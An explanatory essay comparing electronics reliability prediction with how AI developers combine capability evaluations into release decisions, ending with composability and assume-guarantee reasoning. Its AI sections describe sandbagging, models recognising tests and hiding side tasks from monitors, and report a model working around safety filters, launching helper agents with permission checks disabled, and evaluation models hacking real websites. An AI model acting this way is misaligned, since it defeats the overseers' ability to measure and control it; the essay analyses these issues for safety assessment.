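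The calculation also requires that the added stress leave the failure mechanism unchanged. Melting solder in an oven, for example, does not show whether it would have cracked after ten years on a desk. Lindsey warns that too much stress may introduce a different mechanism, and her handbook includes a caution from NASA's electronic parts group that engineers cannot simply pick a hotter test to meet a schedule. According to *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2007), engineers typically justify extrapolating to ordinary stress, "correctly or incorrectly", by a physical model or by experience with similar units. The test cannot show whether that justification is correct, because nobody has yet observed the product at ordinary stress for long enough.

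### Predictions against field results

Researchers have published fewer direct comparisons with field data for physics-of-failure predictions than for handbook predictions, and the results are mixed. The most favourable result comes from Wyrwas and colleagues, who used Motorola's records of communication products shipped between 2002 and 2009. Their software models four failure mechanisms inside a chip and adds up the resulting rates, weighting them by what each block of circuitry does. The rates below are in failures per billion hours.

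| Component | Field | Physics-of-failure software | MIL-HDBK-217 | Telcordia (1997) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 MB memory | 689 | 730 | 18.6 | 15.4 |
| 512 MB memory | 415 | 418 | 18.6 | 15.4 |
| 1 GB memory | 821 | 1,012 | 18.6 | 15.4 |
| Microcontroller | 220 | 249 | 18.1 | 27.0 |
| Pentium processor | 144 | 291 | 2,691.3 | 67.5 |

The software's predictions are 1% to 23% too high for four of the components and too high by a factor of two for the processor. The predicted order is right for nine of the ten possible pairs of components. The military handbook's rates are too low by factors of 12 to 44 for the same four components and too high by a factor of 19 for the processor, which was the most reliable of the five.

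Several facts give reason to discount this result. Wyrwas worked for the company that built the software, and the five components were a small selection from the 56 types of chip in the failure records. The field rates are also less certain than they look. The calculation assumes that the memory and the processor run 16 hours a day, and for the microcontroller, a simple count gives 220 failures per billion hours while a fuller statistical analysis of the same records gives 293.

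Wyrwas and colleagues also compare their software with the standard hot test, which yields a failure rate of 51 for all five components. Part of the software's advantage in this comparison comes from the smaller sample size it assumes. A test with no failures can only set an upper limit on the failure rate, and a smaller sample gives a higher limit. The figure of 51 comes from 231 devices at 60% confidence, while the software starts from a test of 25 devices at 50% confidence. With the software's numbers, the hot-test formula gives about 355, well inside the range of the field results. The software's ability to distinguish between the components is better evidence in its favor, because the hot test gives them all the same rate.

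Oguibe and Williams had less success. They tested software from the University of Maryland, where the handbooks' leading critics worked, for a group of British companies that wanted to know whether the approach was worth adopting. The software correctly identified which joints failed on the aerospace board and which tended to fail sooner. But its predicted lifetimes were less than a tenth of those seen in the field for chips soldered directly to the board, and several orders of magnitude too long for chips on flexible metal leads. After talking to the software's developers, Oguibe and Williams changed one empirical factor from 1.0 to 0.42, which raised the predicted life of one chip from 22 cycles to 163. They found no clearly established rule for choosing the factor.

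A prediction that is right about where a failure will occur but wrong about when is still very useful to a designer, because it shows which joint to strengthen. It is much less useful to someone who needs assurance that failures will stay below a stated rate.

### Watching the hardware in use

Some of the error comes from not knowing the conditions in which a product will be used. Mishra (2003), in *Life Consumption Monitoring for Electronics*, says these conditions are often the most uncertain input to a prediction, so he tried measuring them. He mounted a circuit board under the hood of a car, recorded its temperature and vibration, and each day used a version of the Maryland software to calculate how much of the solder's life was gone. He then repeated the experiment with an identical board.

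| Estimate of life, in days | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| From published data on car environments | 34 | 33 |
| From measured conditions | 40 | 61 |
| Actual life | 39 | 66 |

The first board was tested in the car over the winter and the second over the summer, on different roads. Published data on car environments gave almost the same forecast for both, and for the second board the forecast was half its actual life. Even a forecast based on the conditions recorded for the first board would have given the second only 46 days. During the first experiment another car hit the test car, an event no advance forecast would have included. The jolt was about ten times as strong as those in normal driving, and including the recorded shock shortened the estimated life by six days.

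The main cause of damage also depended on the measured conditions. Vibration did 95% of the calculated damage to the first board and 87% to the second, but almost none to the aerospace board. An engineer who assumed that the main cause was the same on all three would have modelled the wrong mechanism.

Mishra's final estimates used measurements from nearly the whole life of each board, so they were closer to fuel gauge readings than to ordinary forecasts. The boards were also simple, with one dominant failure mechanism and lives of a few weeks. Still, such estimates are valuable to someone who can replace a board before it fails, and monitoring provides information about the individual unit that a population failure rate cannot.

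Electronics Cooling lists other uses of monitoring. One design puts a small test cell on a chip and runs it at a higher voltage than its neighbours, so that its insulation breaks down first and gives warning. Sun Microsystems monitored its servers with software that learned how temperatures, voltages and currents normally vary together and raised an alarm when they departed from that pattern. This method can work without a model of any failure mechanism. In a test of 96 capacitors, monitoring detected all eight failures but gave advance notice of only five. Forecasts for the space shuttle gave the electronics in its robotic arm another twenty years and the circuit cards in its booster rockets another forty missions without electrical failure. The shuttle retired in 2011, before anyone could check either forecast.

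### How NASA combines the mechanisms

Each of these models covers one process. A formula for corrosion, for example, doesn't cover solder fatigue or radiation damage. Lindsey therefore warns against assuming that any single physics-of-failure model represents an item's full likelihood of failure, and asks analysts to cover every possible mechanism and combine the results. The method for combining them depends on whether the results overlap.

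Lindsey calls two results inclusive when one already covers the failures in the other. Adding them would count those failures twice, so the analyst chooses one. In her example, a handbook calculation gives 1.33 failures per million hours, and an estimate updated with experience gives 0.395. The analyst chooses the updated estimate because it is closer to the rate in records of use, about 0.097, though it is still about four times that rate. Lindsey concedes that such choices can be subjective and suggests giving decision-makers a range.

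Results are complementary when they concern different failures that do not affect each other. Suppose a component designed for use on Earth has a 0.2 probability of failing from ordinary causes during a space mission, and a 0.7 probability of failing from radiation. The probability that at least one of these happens is

0.2 + 0.7 − (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.76.

The subtraction removes the cases in which both happen, which the sum would otherwise count twice.

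Results are interrelated when they partly overlap or when one failure makes the other more likely. Lindsey expects this to be the most common situation. Her example is a part that does not meet its specification, where the analyst has to decide whether to use it anyway. The ordinary probability of failure is 0.2, the probability of failure from the defect is 0.12, and the combined figure is 0.2 + 0.12 − 0.024 = 0.296. The example is meant to show how to handle dependence, but the 0.024 it subtracts is 0.2 × 0.12, the overlap between two independent failures. With real dependence, the answer could lie anywhere from 0.2, if the defect only causes failures that would have happened anyway, to 0.32, if the two failures never occur together. To narrow that range, an engineer needs evidence about the two failures jointly, which separate models of each do not provide.

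### Two camps with much in common

Critics of handbooks wrote as if engineers had to choose between handbook methods and physics of failure. Peter and colleagues considered the handbook methods detrimental to the reliability profession, and Electronics Cooling described those who kept trying to improve them as "misguided practitioners". In NASA's handbook, however, Lindsey lets analysts use physics-of-failure methods alongside published failure rates or instead of them, and devotes a chapter to statistical methods, including the constant failure rate.

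She also shows how to start from a handbook rate and correct it with experience. The method treats the rate as if it came from earlier observations, and the analyst's uncertainty determines how many. With a handbook rate of 1.33 failures per million hours and an uncertainty of 50%, the rate counts as 4 failures in about 3 million hours. If the analyst then observes r failures in T million hours, the new estimate is

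(4 + r) / (3 + T) failures per million hours.

Three million hours without a failure would halve the estimate to about 0.67. As more experience accumulates, the handbook figure has less influence on the estimate, so an error in it matters less.

Physics-of-failure methods have kept much of the handbooks' arithmetic. *Physics Based Reliability Prediction* (2024), a conference presentation, describes a method that gives each known failure mechanism a constant rate, assumes that stress accelerates each one independently, and adds the rates. The handbook calculation is the same, except that it adds rates for parts instead of mechanisms. Electronics Cooling had condemned one of the handbooks as "erroneous science" for treating solder failures and temperature cycling in much the same way. The constant-rate assumption does sometimes fit the data. When Wyrwas and colleagues fitted a curve to the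 microcontroller's failures, the parameter that equals 1 for a constant rate was 1.03, and the other four components also fitted the assumption.

Physics-of-failure analysis ties each failure rate in the sum to a mechanism, so the engineer knows which conditions would change the rate and can recalculate it when the product moves somewhere hotter. An engineer using rates from old field records has no such guidance unless the new conditions resemble the old ones.

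### From mechanisms to a whole system

Gathering that extra knowledge takes much more work than a parts-count prediction, which needs little more than a parts list. To model one board with 28 devices, Oguibe and Williams needed the properties of seven materials, the size and power of the devices, and details of how the board was mounted and cooled. Chip buyers rarely have such information about the inside of a chip, so Wyrwas and colleagues designed their software to work from data sheets, with minimal access to manufacturers' data. The software combines failure mechanisms using proprietary weights, so its results are hard for a customer to check.

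Physical models can also go out of date. Once the insulating layer in a transistor became thinner than about 5 nanometres, engineers needed a different formula for its breakdown. The software's models only covered chips with features down to 90 nanometres, but by 2015, as Peter and colleagues noted, manufacturers were selling chips with 22-nanometre features. Engineers also can't tell from a model of a known failure mechanism whether a new material or a smaller transistor has introduced another.

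Failure mechanisms also affect one another. Wyrwas and colleagues write that possible interactions need serious investigation, but leave them out of their calculation "for practical reasons". Mishra, like Oguibe and Williams, used Miner's rule to combine the effects of heat and vibration. The rule adds up the fraction of life that each stress consumes. If a joint can survive 10,000 small swings or 1,000 large ones, then 5,000 small swings and 300 large ones use up 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 of its life. The rule gives the same total whatever order the swings come in, but in real materials the order can change the amount of damage. So even for a single joint, adding up correct results for each separate stress may give the wrong lifetime.

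A set of component models, like the handbook sum, leaves out many of a product's failures. In the Motorola records, integrated circuits account for 21% of electrical failures, and another 44% are listed only as "card", with no specific component named. Component failures can also share a cause. When a cooling fan stops, heat speeds up damage throughout the cabinet, so the failures are no longer independent.

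Even a correct failure rate for every component does not determine how often the system fails. Lindsey's treatment of radiation in spacecraft shows why. Cosmic rays can upset a chip, and physicists can estimate how often from tests of the chip and measurements of the particles in its orbit. Frequent upsets may be acceptable in a memory that detects and corrects its own errors. But one upset at the wrong time in a power circuit may reset a whole box of equipment, and any interruption to the electronics that guide a docking could end the mission. Engineers therefore need a separate analysis of the spacecraft's functions to determine which upsets matter.

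## How do AI developers draw safety conclusions from separate capability evaluations?

The largest AI developers publish policies that divide the most serious risks into areas, such as biological weapons and automated research, and set a capability threshold for each. Testers judge whether a new model has reached each threshold, and senior managers decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Developers do not add up the results the way a handbook user adds up the failure rates of parts.

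### From test results to a release decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. The table lists them with the verdicts on Claude Mythos 5.1 from its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on testing the model. "Misaligned" describes an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions.

| Area | Threshold | Verdict, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
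| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Reached |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replaces rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Risk low, previously very low |
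| Automated research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Risk low |

Each verdict combines several kinds of evidence. For weapons, Anthropic uses manual tests and automated ones, such as designing RNA sequences. For research, it lists the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, measures how much the model speeds up work inside the company, and considers tests by METR, an independent evaluator. Cyberattack tests have their own chapter, but cyberattack is not one of the four thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice.

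Anthropic's decisions used to be tied more closely to evaluation results. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy matched each capability level to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. Since February 2026 the policy has relied on "strong arguments" for safety, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, its experts write a risk report in which they estimate the risk remaining in each area after safeguards and weigh it against the benefits. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

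Developers rarely make a simple choice between releasing a model and withholding it. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.1 to the public with biology and cybersecurity filters, and offers the same model to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, with looser filters. The successors it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) follow the same arrangement.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set capability thresholds for separate areas of risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September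 2025 version, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Its evaluations are meant to give warning before a model reaches a level. If a model does reach one, its safety case is reviewed before release.

Developers have usually released models even when they reached a threshold. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, notes that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, and released the models with stronger safeguards.

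### Does anyone estimate the total?

Anthropic requires each risk report to assess overall risk as well as the risk in each area, but the ratings are in words. In August 2026, two of the four ratings became worse, though neither rose above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by the security blogger at rud.is. Two risks rated "low" might add up to another "low" or to something higher, and a reader can't tell which without numbers. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an engineer who previously assessed risks at ExxonMobil reports knowing of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk left after its safeguards.

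OpenAI once had an explicit rule that a model's overall risk rating was the highest rating it received in any area. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o "medium" overall because persuasion was borderline medium, although the other three areas were low. This is a sensible way to decide how strict the safeguards should be, but it does not estimate total risk. If each of four areas carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe in a year, the rule would give 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3.9%.

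The nearest thing to a handbook formula is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, and it covers only misalignment. As Mowshowitz restates it, the total is the sum of expected harm from three sources: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each source,

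expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Mowshowitz accepts this as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. Anthropic describes them with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The terms also share the premise that current models have little ability to act covertly, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this premise were false. Together, its claims implied a "very low" risk, but Anthropic raised this to "low" because it had become less certain of them.

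Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most powerful models who sign it agree to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define tiers and allow a safety margin. They must then determine whether each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. The code does not prescribe a method for judging the overall risk from the separate ones. This is the hardest step, and it is left to developers, who have an interest in releasing their models. Each developer must describe and justify the method it uses.

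In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao argues that safety evidence is fragmented because nobody has defined how to combine it, and proposes storing each test result in a standard format that software can combine automatically. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, and a "conservative" rule gives the pair the lower score. But the pair's true score can be lower than 0.6. It is 0.4 if the pair succeeds only when both models are right and they never fail on the same input. Even with a standard format, someone has to know how the models' failures overlap to combine their scores correctly.

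### The inability argument

When a model falls short of a threshold, developers can argue that it is too weak to cause the harm in question. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* cites a published template of it for cyberattack. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm requires a certain capability.
2. The test tasks are no harder than the real ones.
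3. Testing drew out the model's full ability.
4. The model failed the tests.
5. Therefore, the risk of this harm is low.

Developers argue that a model with the capability would have passed the evaluation. This model did not pass, so it lacks the capability, and the harm cannot happen without that capability. The argument is valid, so critics have to dispute its premises or the further step from "the harm cannot happen" to "the risk is low".

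An AI may also cause harm by a route that developers did not test. Anthropic set its threshold for novel weapons on the assumption that a shortage of experts is the main barrier. Mowshowitz finds this reasonable as the primary scenario but worries about testing for it alone. He objects more strongly to Anthropic's list of eight pathways to sabotage, such as planting back doors in code or corrupting the training data of later models, because ruling out those eight does not rule out others. Anthropic's sabotage scenarios concern intentional harm, but he points to an episode at OpenAI in which most of the harm was incidental to what the AI was doing. It ended with a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

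Defenders can reply by looking for a step that every route must include. For example, anyone who wants to release a pathogen has to produce it first, however they learned to. This reply works well for weapons, where the physical process is fairly well understood. It is much weaker for sabotage by an AI system, because nobody has a comparable list of necessary steps, and abilities that look harmless in separate tests may be harmful in combination.

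The second premise fails when the tests are too hard, because a model can then fail them despite having the ability they test for. Some test tasks are broken. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys. Measured accuracy rose significantly. That benchmark does not test dangerous abilities, but similar errors in a weapons test would make a capable model look safe.

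Testers can choose tasks that are clearly easier than the real ones, so that a failure is stronger evidence that the model can't do the real ones. But models learn to pass easy tests sooner, and a pass doesn't show that the model can do the real task, so the tests that best support an inability argument are likely to be the first to stop being useful. When Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on running online influence campaigns, the score fell in the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test's targets were simulated people and because the test appeared saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between strong models. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have also saturated.

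The third premise has failed through ordinary testing mistakes. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that some of its evaluations before October 2024 did not use basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer, or having it reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have underestimated the model by much. More effort and outside testers can fix this kind of mistake.

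A capability evaluation may understate what a model can do if the model recognises the test and performs worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Mythos 5.1 is also among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without being detected. Anthropic responds by testing for covert abilities directly and by analysing the model's internal activity. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert abilities might hide them in those tests too, although he thinks current models probably lack such abilities. Analysing internal activity is the better of the two methods because it doesn't depend on trusting the model's output.

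A model that fails every attempt at a task in testing may still succeed if someone tries more times. If it fails all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can run more attempts and read the transcripts to see how close the model came. The problem matters most for cyberattacks, where an attacker can often see at once whether an attempt worked and start again, whereas a failed attempt in a biology laboratory may set an attacker back by weeks.

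The conclusion also goes out of date. Anthropic's earlier policy called for tests with enough margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that it could not predict the margin confidently with its methods. It now relies on regular risk reports, plus a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. Users can still give the model better tools between these assessments.

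The argument gives much less assurance than any of its premises because doubts about them add up. An assessor who is 90% confident in each of the four premises can be only 66% confident that all four are true if the doubts are independent, and possibly as little as 60% if they are not. This doesn't put the chance of harm at one in three, since a model may be harmless even when the argument for its harmlessness is bad. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an inability argument about cyber misuse. They found this difficult, though the attempt could help improve the argument.

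Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. The same month, it wrote that ruling out that its models had reached its threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk, citing significant problems with the rigour of the argument.

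Once a model reaches a capability threshold, as Mythos 5.1 has for known weapons, its developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The safety case then depends on safeguards, which need a different kind of evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's biology filters were missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A test of how well a filter recognises dangerous requests would not have revealed that the filter was not switched on.

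### What an average score hides

Most evaluations report the share of tasks that a model completes. Readers can't tell from that figure alone whether the model always fails the same few tasks or fails tasks at random.

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures that separate reliability from accuracy. For one of them, they run every task several times, find the share p of runs that succeed, and calculate

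consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Two hypothetical agents could both average a 90% success rate, even though Agent X always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth, while Agent Y completes each task nine times in ten.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
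| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| A random task succeeds five times out of five | 90% | 59% |
| A random task succeeds at least once in five | 90% | 99.999% |

An airline would probably prefer X, because its staff can learn which requests not to give it. An attacker would prefer Y, because it can sometimes complete every task and the attacker can retry when it fails. Inconsistency makes an agent worse for ordinary work but may make it more useful for an attack, so a developer needs to know whether a score measures how reliably the agent succeeds or whether it can succeed at all.

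An AI agent's inconsistency offers some protection against harms that take many steps, and Anthropic (2025) relied partly on this in a pilot report on sabotage. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step plan on 36% of attempts. But this protection depends on the agent being unable to correct its mistakes. If it can notice a failed step and try it once more, it will complete the plan on 95% of attempts.

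The other measures cover robustness (how much accuracy falls when conditions change), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. Rabanser and colleagues applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Overall reliability improved moderately across these releases in customer service and barely on the general tasks, although accuracy rose. Most models handled simulated failures of their software tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The results come from two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. Developers have since released newer models, so the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed.

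Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because, they argue, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% should not get credit for the 99%. Their safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It multiplies the probability of a violation by the average severity, counting a minor violation as 0.25 and a serious one as 1, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits a serious violation on 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does an agent that commits a minor one on 4%. The difference between these agents might not matter to a company that issues refunds, but it should matter to a hospital.

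### How far the comparison with handbooks holds

Capability scores are generic, much like the early handbook's single rate for every integrated circuit, but in both cases the user wants to know about one product in one place. A benchmark score describes how a model performs on standard tasks with one set of tools, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that its reliability could look very different with another set of tools.

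AI developers also reuse old risk ratings for new models, as engineers reused old figures for components that weren't in the handbook. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) judges the model's alignment risk partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk the company had rated very low. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general rating for misalignment risk to low, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The comparison between the two models may have been accurate, but the risk rating used as its reference point had changed.

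Capability tests become outdated faster than the handbooks' failure rates did. An outdated handbook model still produced a number, as a saturated test does, but a good evaluator knows to disregard the saturated test's result, as Anthropic did with the influence campaigns. Evaluators then usually rely on judgement, much as the handbooks did. In 217Plus, the predicted failure rate depended heavily on an assessor's grading of the company. A reader could calculate how much that grading changed the prediction, whereas no one can say how large the difference is between an evaluator's "low" and "very low".

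Institutions asked for these verdicts before anyone could supply good ones, as satellite buyers did with failure rates. AI policies and the EU code require a verdict in each area by the time a model is released, and the developer that wants to release it also chooses the tests and makes the decision. Anthropic commits to an outside review if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. It also commits to one if its oversight trust requests it, though that review may be private or cover only part of the report. Anthropic aims to make public outside reviews routine.

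Separate thresholds avoid one problem with adding up failure rates, which is that many good parts can hide a bad one. A model that reaches the threshold for weapons has reached it no matter how harmless it is in other areas. But like the handbooks, the thresholds don't account for causes of failure that aren't on the list. Most electronic failures turned out to have causes outside the parts list, and nobody knows what share of serious AI harms would come through the areas that developers test. Developers also have no design drawing to show what their list has missed, because capabilities aren't parts.

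Unlike handbook users, AI developers have to deal with systems that can react to being tested and with people who look for weak points. A solder joint breaks after the same number of temperature swings whether or not an engineer is watching. Old field data misled electronics engineers because products changed, but AI results can become misleading even when the product stays the same. For example, once users share a way around a filter, its measured success rate no longer applies, even if it was correct at the time.

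In another respect, AI evaluators are ahead of the handbooks, because they look at causes. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with permission checks disabled. Reviewers concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. The rate alone would not distinguish those two explanations, which call for different remedies. This work is more like the X-rays of the Westinghouse amplifiers than a table of failure rates. But it covers only what somebody examines. Mowshowitz notes that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company did not notice until a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

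The two cases differ most in their field records. Critics of the handbooks could compare predictions with observed results. Nobody can do this for a verdict that catastrophic risk is low, because the catastrophe has not happened and years without one are weak evidence about a rare event. The engineer writing for MIRI observes that safety engineers usually have years of historical data and detailed causal models, while AI companies have benchmarks. So we cannot infer the size or direction of errors in AI verdicts from the errors in handbook predictions. The handbook case does show that a method can stay in official use for decades while its results are badly wrong, and that people found this out by comparing predictions with outcomes. Developers could make the same comparison now for less serious failures that happen often enough to count, such as unauthorised actions per million tasks, if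 they published a predicted rate before each release.

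## When do results about parts combine into a valid claim about the whole?

Handbook users added up failure rates, and AI developers mostly combine results by judgement. Whether a sum or any other rule gives the right answer depends on the property and on how the parts fit together. For some properties, such as weight, a sum always works. The weights of a car's parts add up to the weight of the car, however the parts are arranged.

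### When a whole is the sum of its parts

The philosopher William Wimsatt calls such a property aggregative. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, sets four conditions for it. The property of the whole must

- stay the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones,
- change only in amount when someone adds or removes parts,
- stay the same when someone takes the parts apart and regroups them, and
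- not depend on parts helping or hindering each other.

Mass meets all four conditions, and it is the only example in Wimsatt's table that he accepts as truly aggregative. Volume does not, because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. The rule for combining the parts need not be addition. In a chain of ideal amplifiers, the total amplification is the product of the separate ones, in any order. But Wimsatt points out that this works only because the amplifiers are connected in a single line. If some of them are side by side, swapping two can change the total. Real amplifiers also distort signals that are too weak or too strong, so their order matters even in a line.

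The handbook's failure rate behaves much like the amplifier chain. If every part failure stops the equipment, the total rate is the same in any order and any grouping, and an extra part adds its own rate. The fourth condition holds only if no part affects another's failures, as a hot chip does when it warms its neighbours. Once the design includes a backup, adding the rates no longer gives the system's failure rate. Suppose a cooling system needs its controller and at least one of two pumps. If the controller fails on 1% of demands and each pump independently fails on 10%, the system fails on about 2%. If the controller's failure probability is swapped with one pump's, the system fails on about 10% of demands, five times as many, even though the three probabilities are the same.

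Safety can violate all four conditions. When an AI agent drafts payments and a clerk checks each one before it goes out, a wrong draft does no harm, but if the clerk checks afterwards, the money may be gone. Letting one agent both draft and approve payments removes the independent check, even though both jobs still get done. Adding a part can create a new kind of danger. For example, a maintenance assistant that can open valves can injure people without misleading a technician. Parts can also hinder each other, as when the Boeing 787's ventilation stopped because other electronics had shut down.

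Inference from parts can still be possible. Wimsatt borrows the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between composed and evolved systems. In a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, an engineer can study each part fully in isolation, then use knowledge of how the parts connect to calculate the behaviour of the whole. In an evolved system, the parts developed together, and it may not be clear what the parts are. The maintenance assistant is mostly a composed system, but the language model inside it is closer to an evolved one, because training adjusts all its parameters together. Methods for composed systems can therefore work on the assistant's diagram of parts even if they don't work on a list of the model's capabilities.

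### Assume-guarantee reasoning

One such method is assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves a property of a whole from what each part guarantees, given stated assumptions about the other parts. Its simplest rule has two premises:

1. Part 1 has property P in any system where assumption A holds.
2. Part 2 ensures A.
3. Therefore, the two parts together have P.

The analyst can check each premise without examining both parts at once. This saves a lot of work, because two parts with a thousand possible states each can have a million combined states.

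For the maintenance assistant, let P be the property that the technician never sees a superseded procedure, and let A be the assumption that every document the search function returns is current. Part 1 is the language model and the code that displays its answer. It satisfies the first premise if it shows only steps from the documents it receives. Part 2 is the document store and its search function, which must return only current documents.

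Writing down A helps the designer find mismatches between the parts. If the store removes old versions in an overnight update, it ensures only that each document was current last night. This is weaker than A, so the conclusion doesn't follow, even if both parts pass their own tests. The designer can make the store update immediately, or settle for a weaker P, such as that no technician sees a procedure more than a day out of date.

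Part 2 must also ensure A without relying on part 1. Suppose the search function finds the right manual whenever the model names the right machine, and the model names the right machine whenever it has the right manual. Both statements can be true even if the assistant starts with the wrong machine and the wrong manual and never corrects either.

In software engineering, a contract is a set of assumptions paired with a set of guarantees. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes contracts for AI agents that allow some misbehaviour. A contract lists what must be true at the start, rules the agent must never break, and rules it may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. The maintenance assistant might have a strict rule against showing superseded procedures and a looser one about citing page numbers. The agent satisfies the contract if it keeps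 to these terms with at least a stated probability.

To combine several contracts, analysts usually multiply the probabilities, which assumes that the parts fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that people routinely state this assumption but rarely test it, and in their own experiment two copies of one model mostly failed on the same tasks. Without assuming independence, an analyst can add up the failure probabilities and subtract the total from 1 to get a minimum probability that every part works. For four parts that each work 99% of the time, both methods give about 96%. For four parts that each work 75% of the time, multiplying gives 32% but the minimum is zero. For m parts, the minimum is zero whenever their average reliability is at or below 1 − 1/m. So when every part must work, independence matters little if the parts are very reliable but can matter a great deal if they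 are not.

### Why learned components resist it

The method needs a precise statement of what each part does, and components made by machine learning don't come with one. The National Academies explain that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Developers rely on the component to respond sensibly to inputs that lie between the examples, but it may have learned a different pattern from the one they intended. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

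Some of the assumptions are also impossible to check in advance. A designer might add a detector that flags inputs unlike any in the training data. To measure how often it misses them, testers need a representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs the system will encounter in use, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can confirm before deployment that they have one.

In the maintenance assistant, the doubtful premise is that the language model adds no steps from memory. Nobody knows how to prove this for a large model. The designer can avoid needing the proof by having the model only choose a document and having ordinary code copy the procedure to the screen word for word. The model then can't alter the procedure, although it can still choose the wrong document.

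### A worked attempt: the taxiing aircraft

Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. A conventional controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

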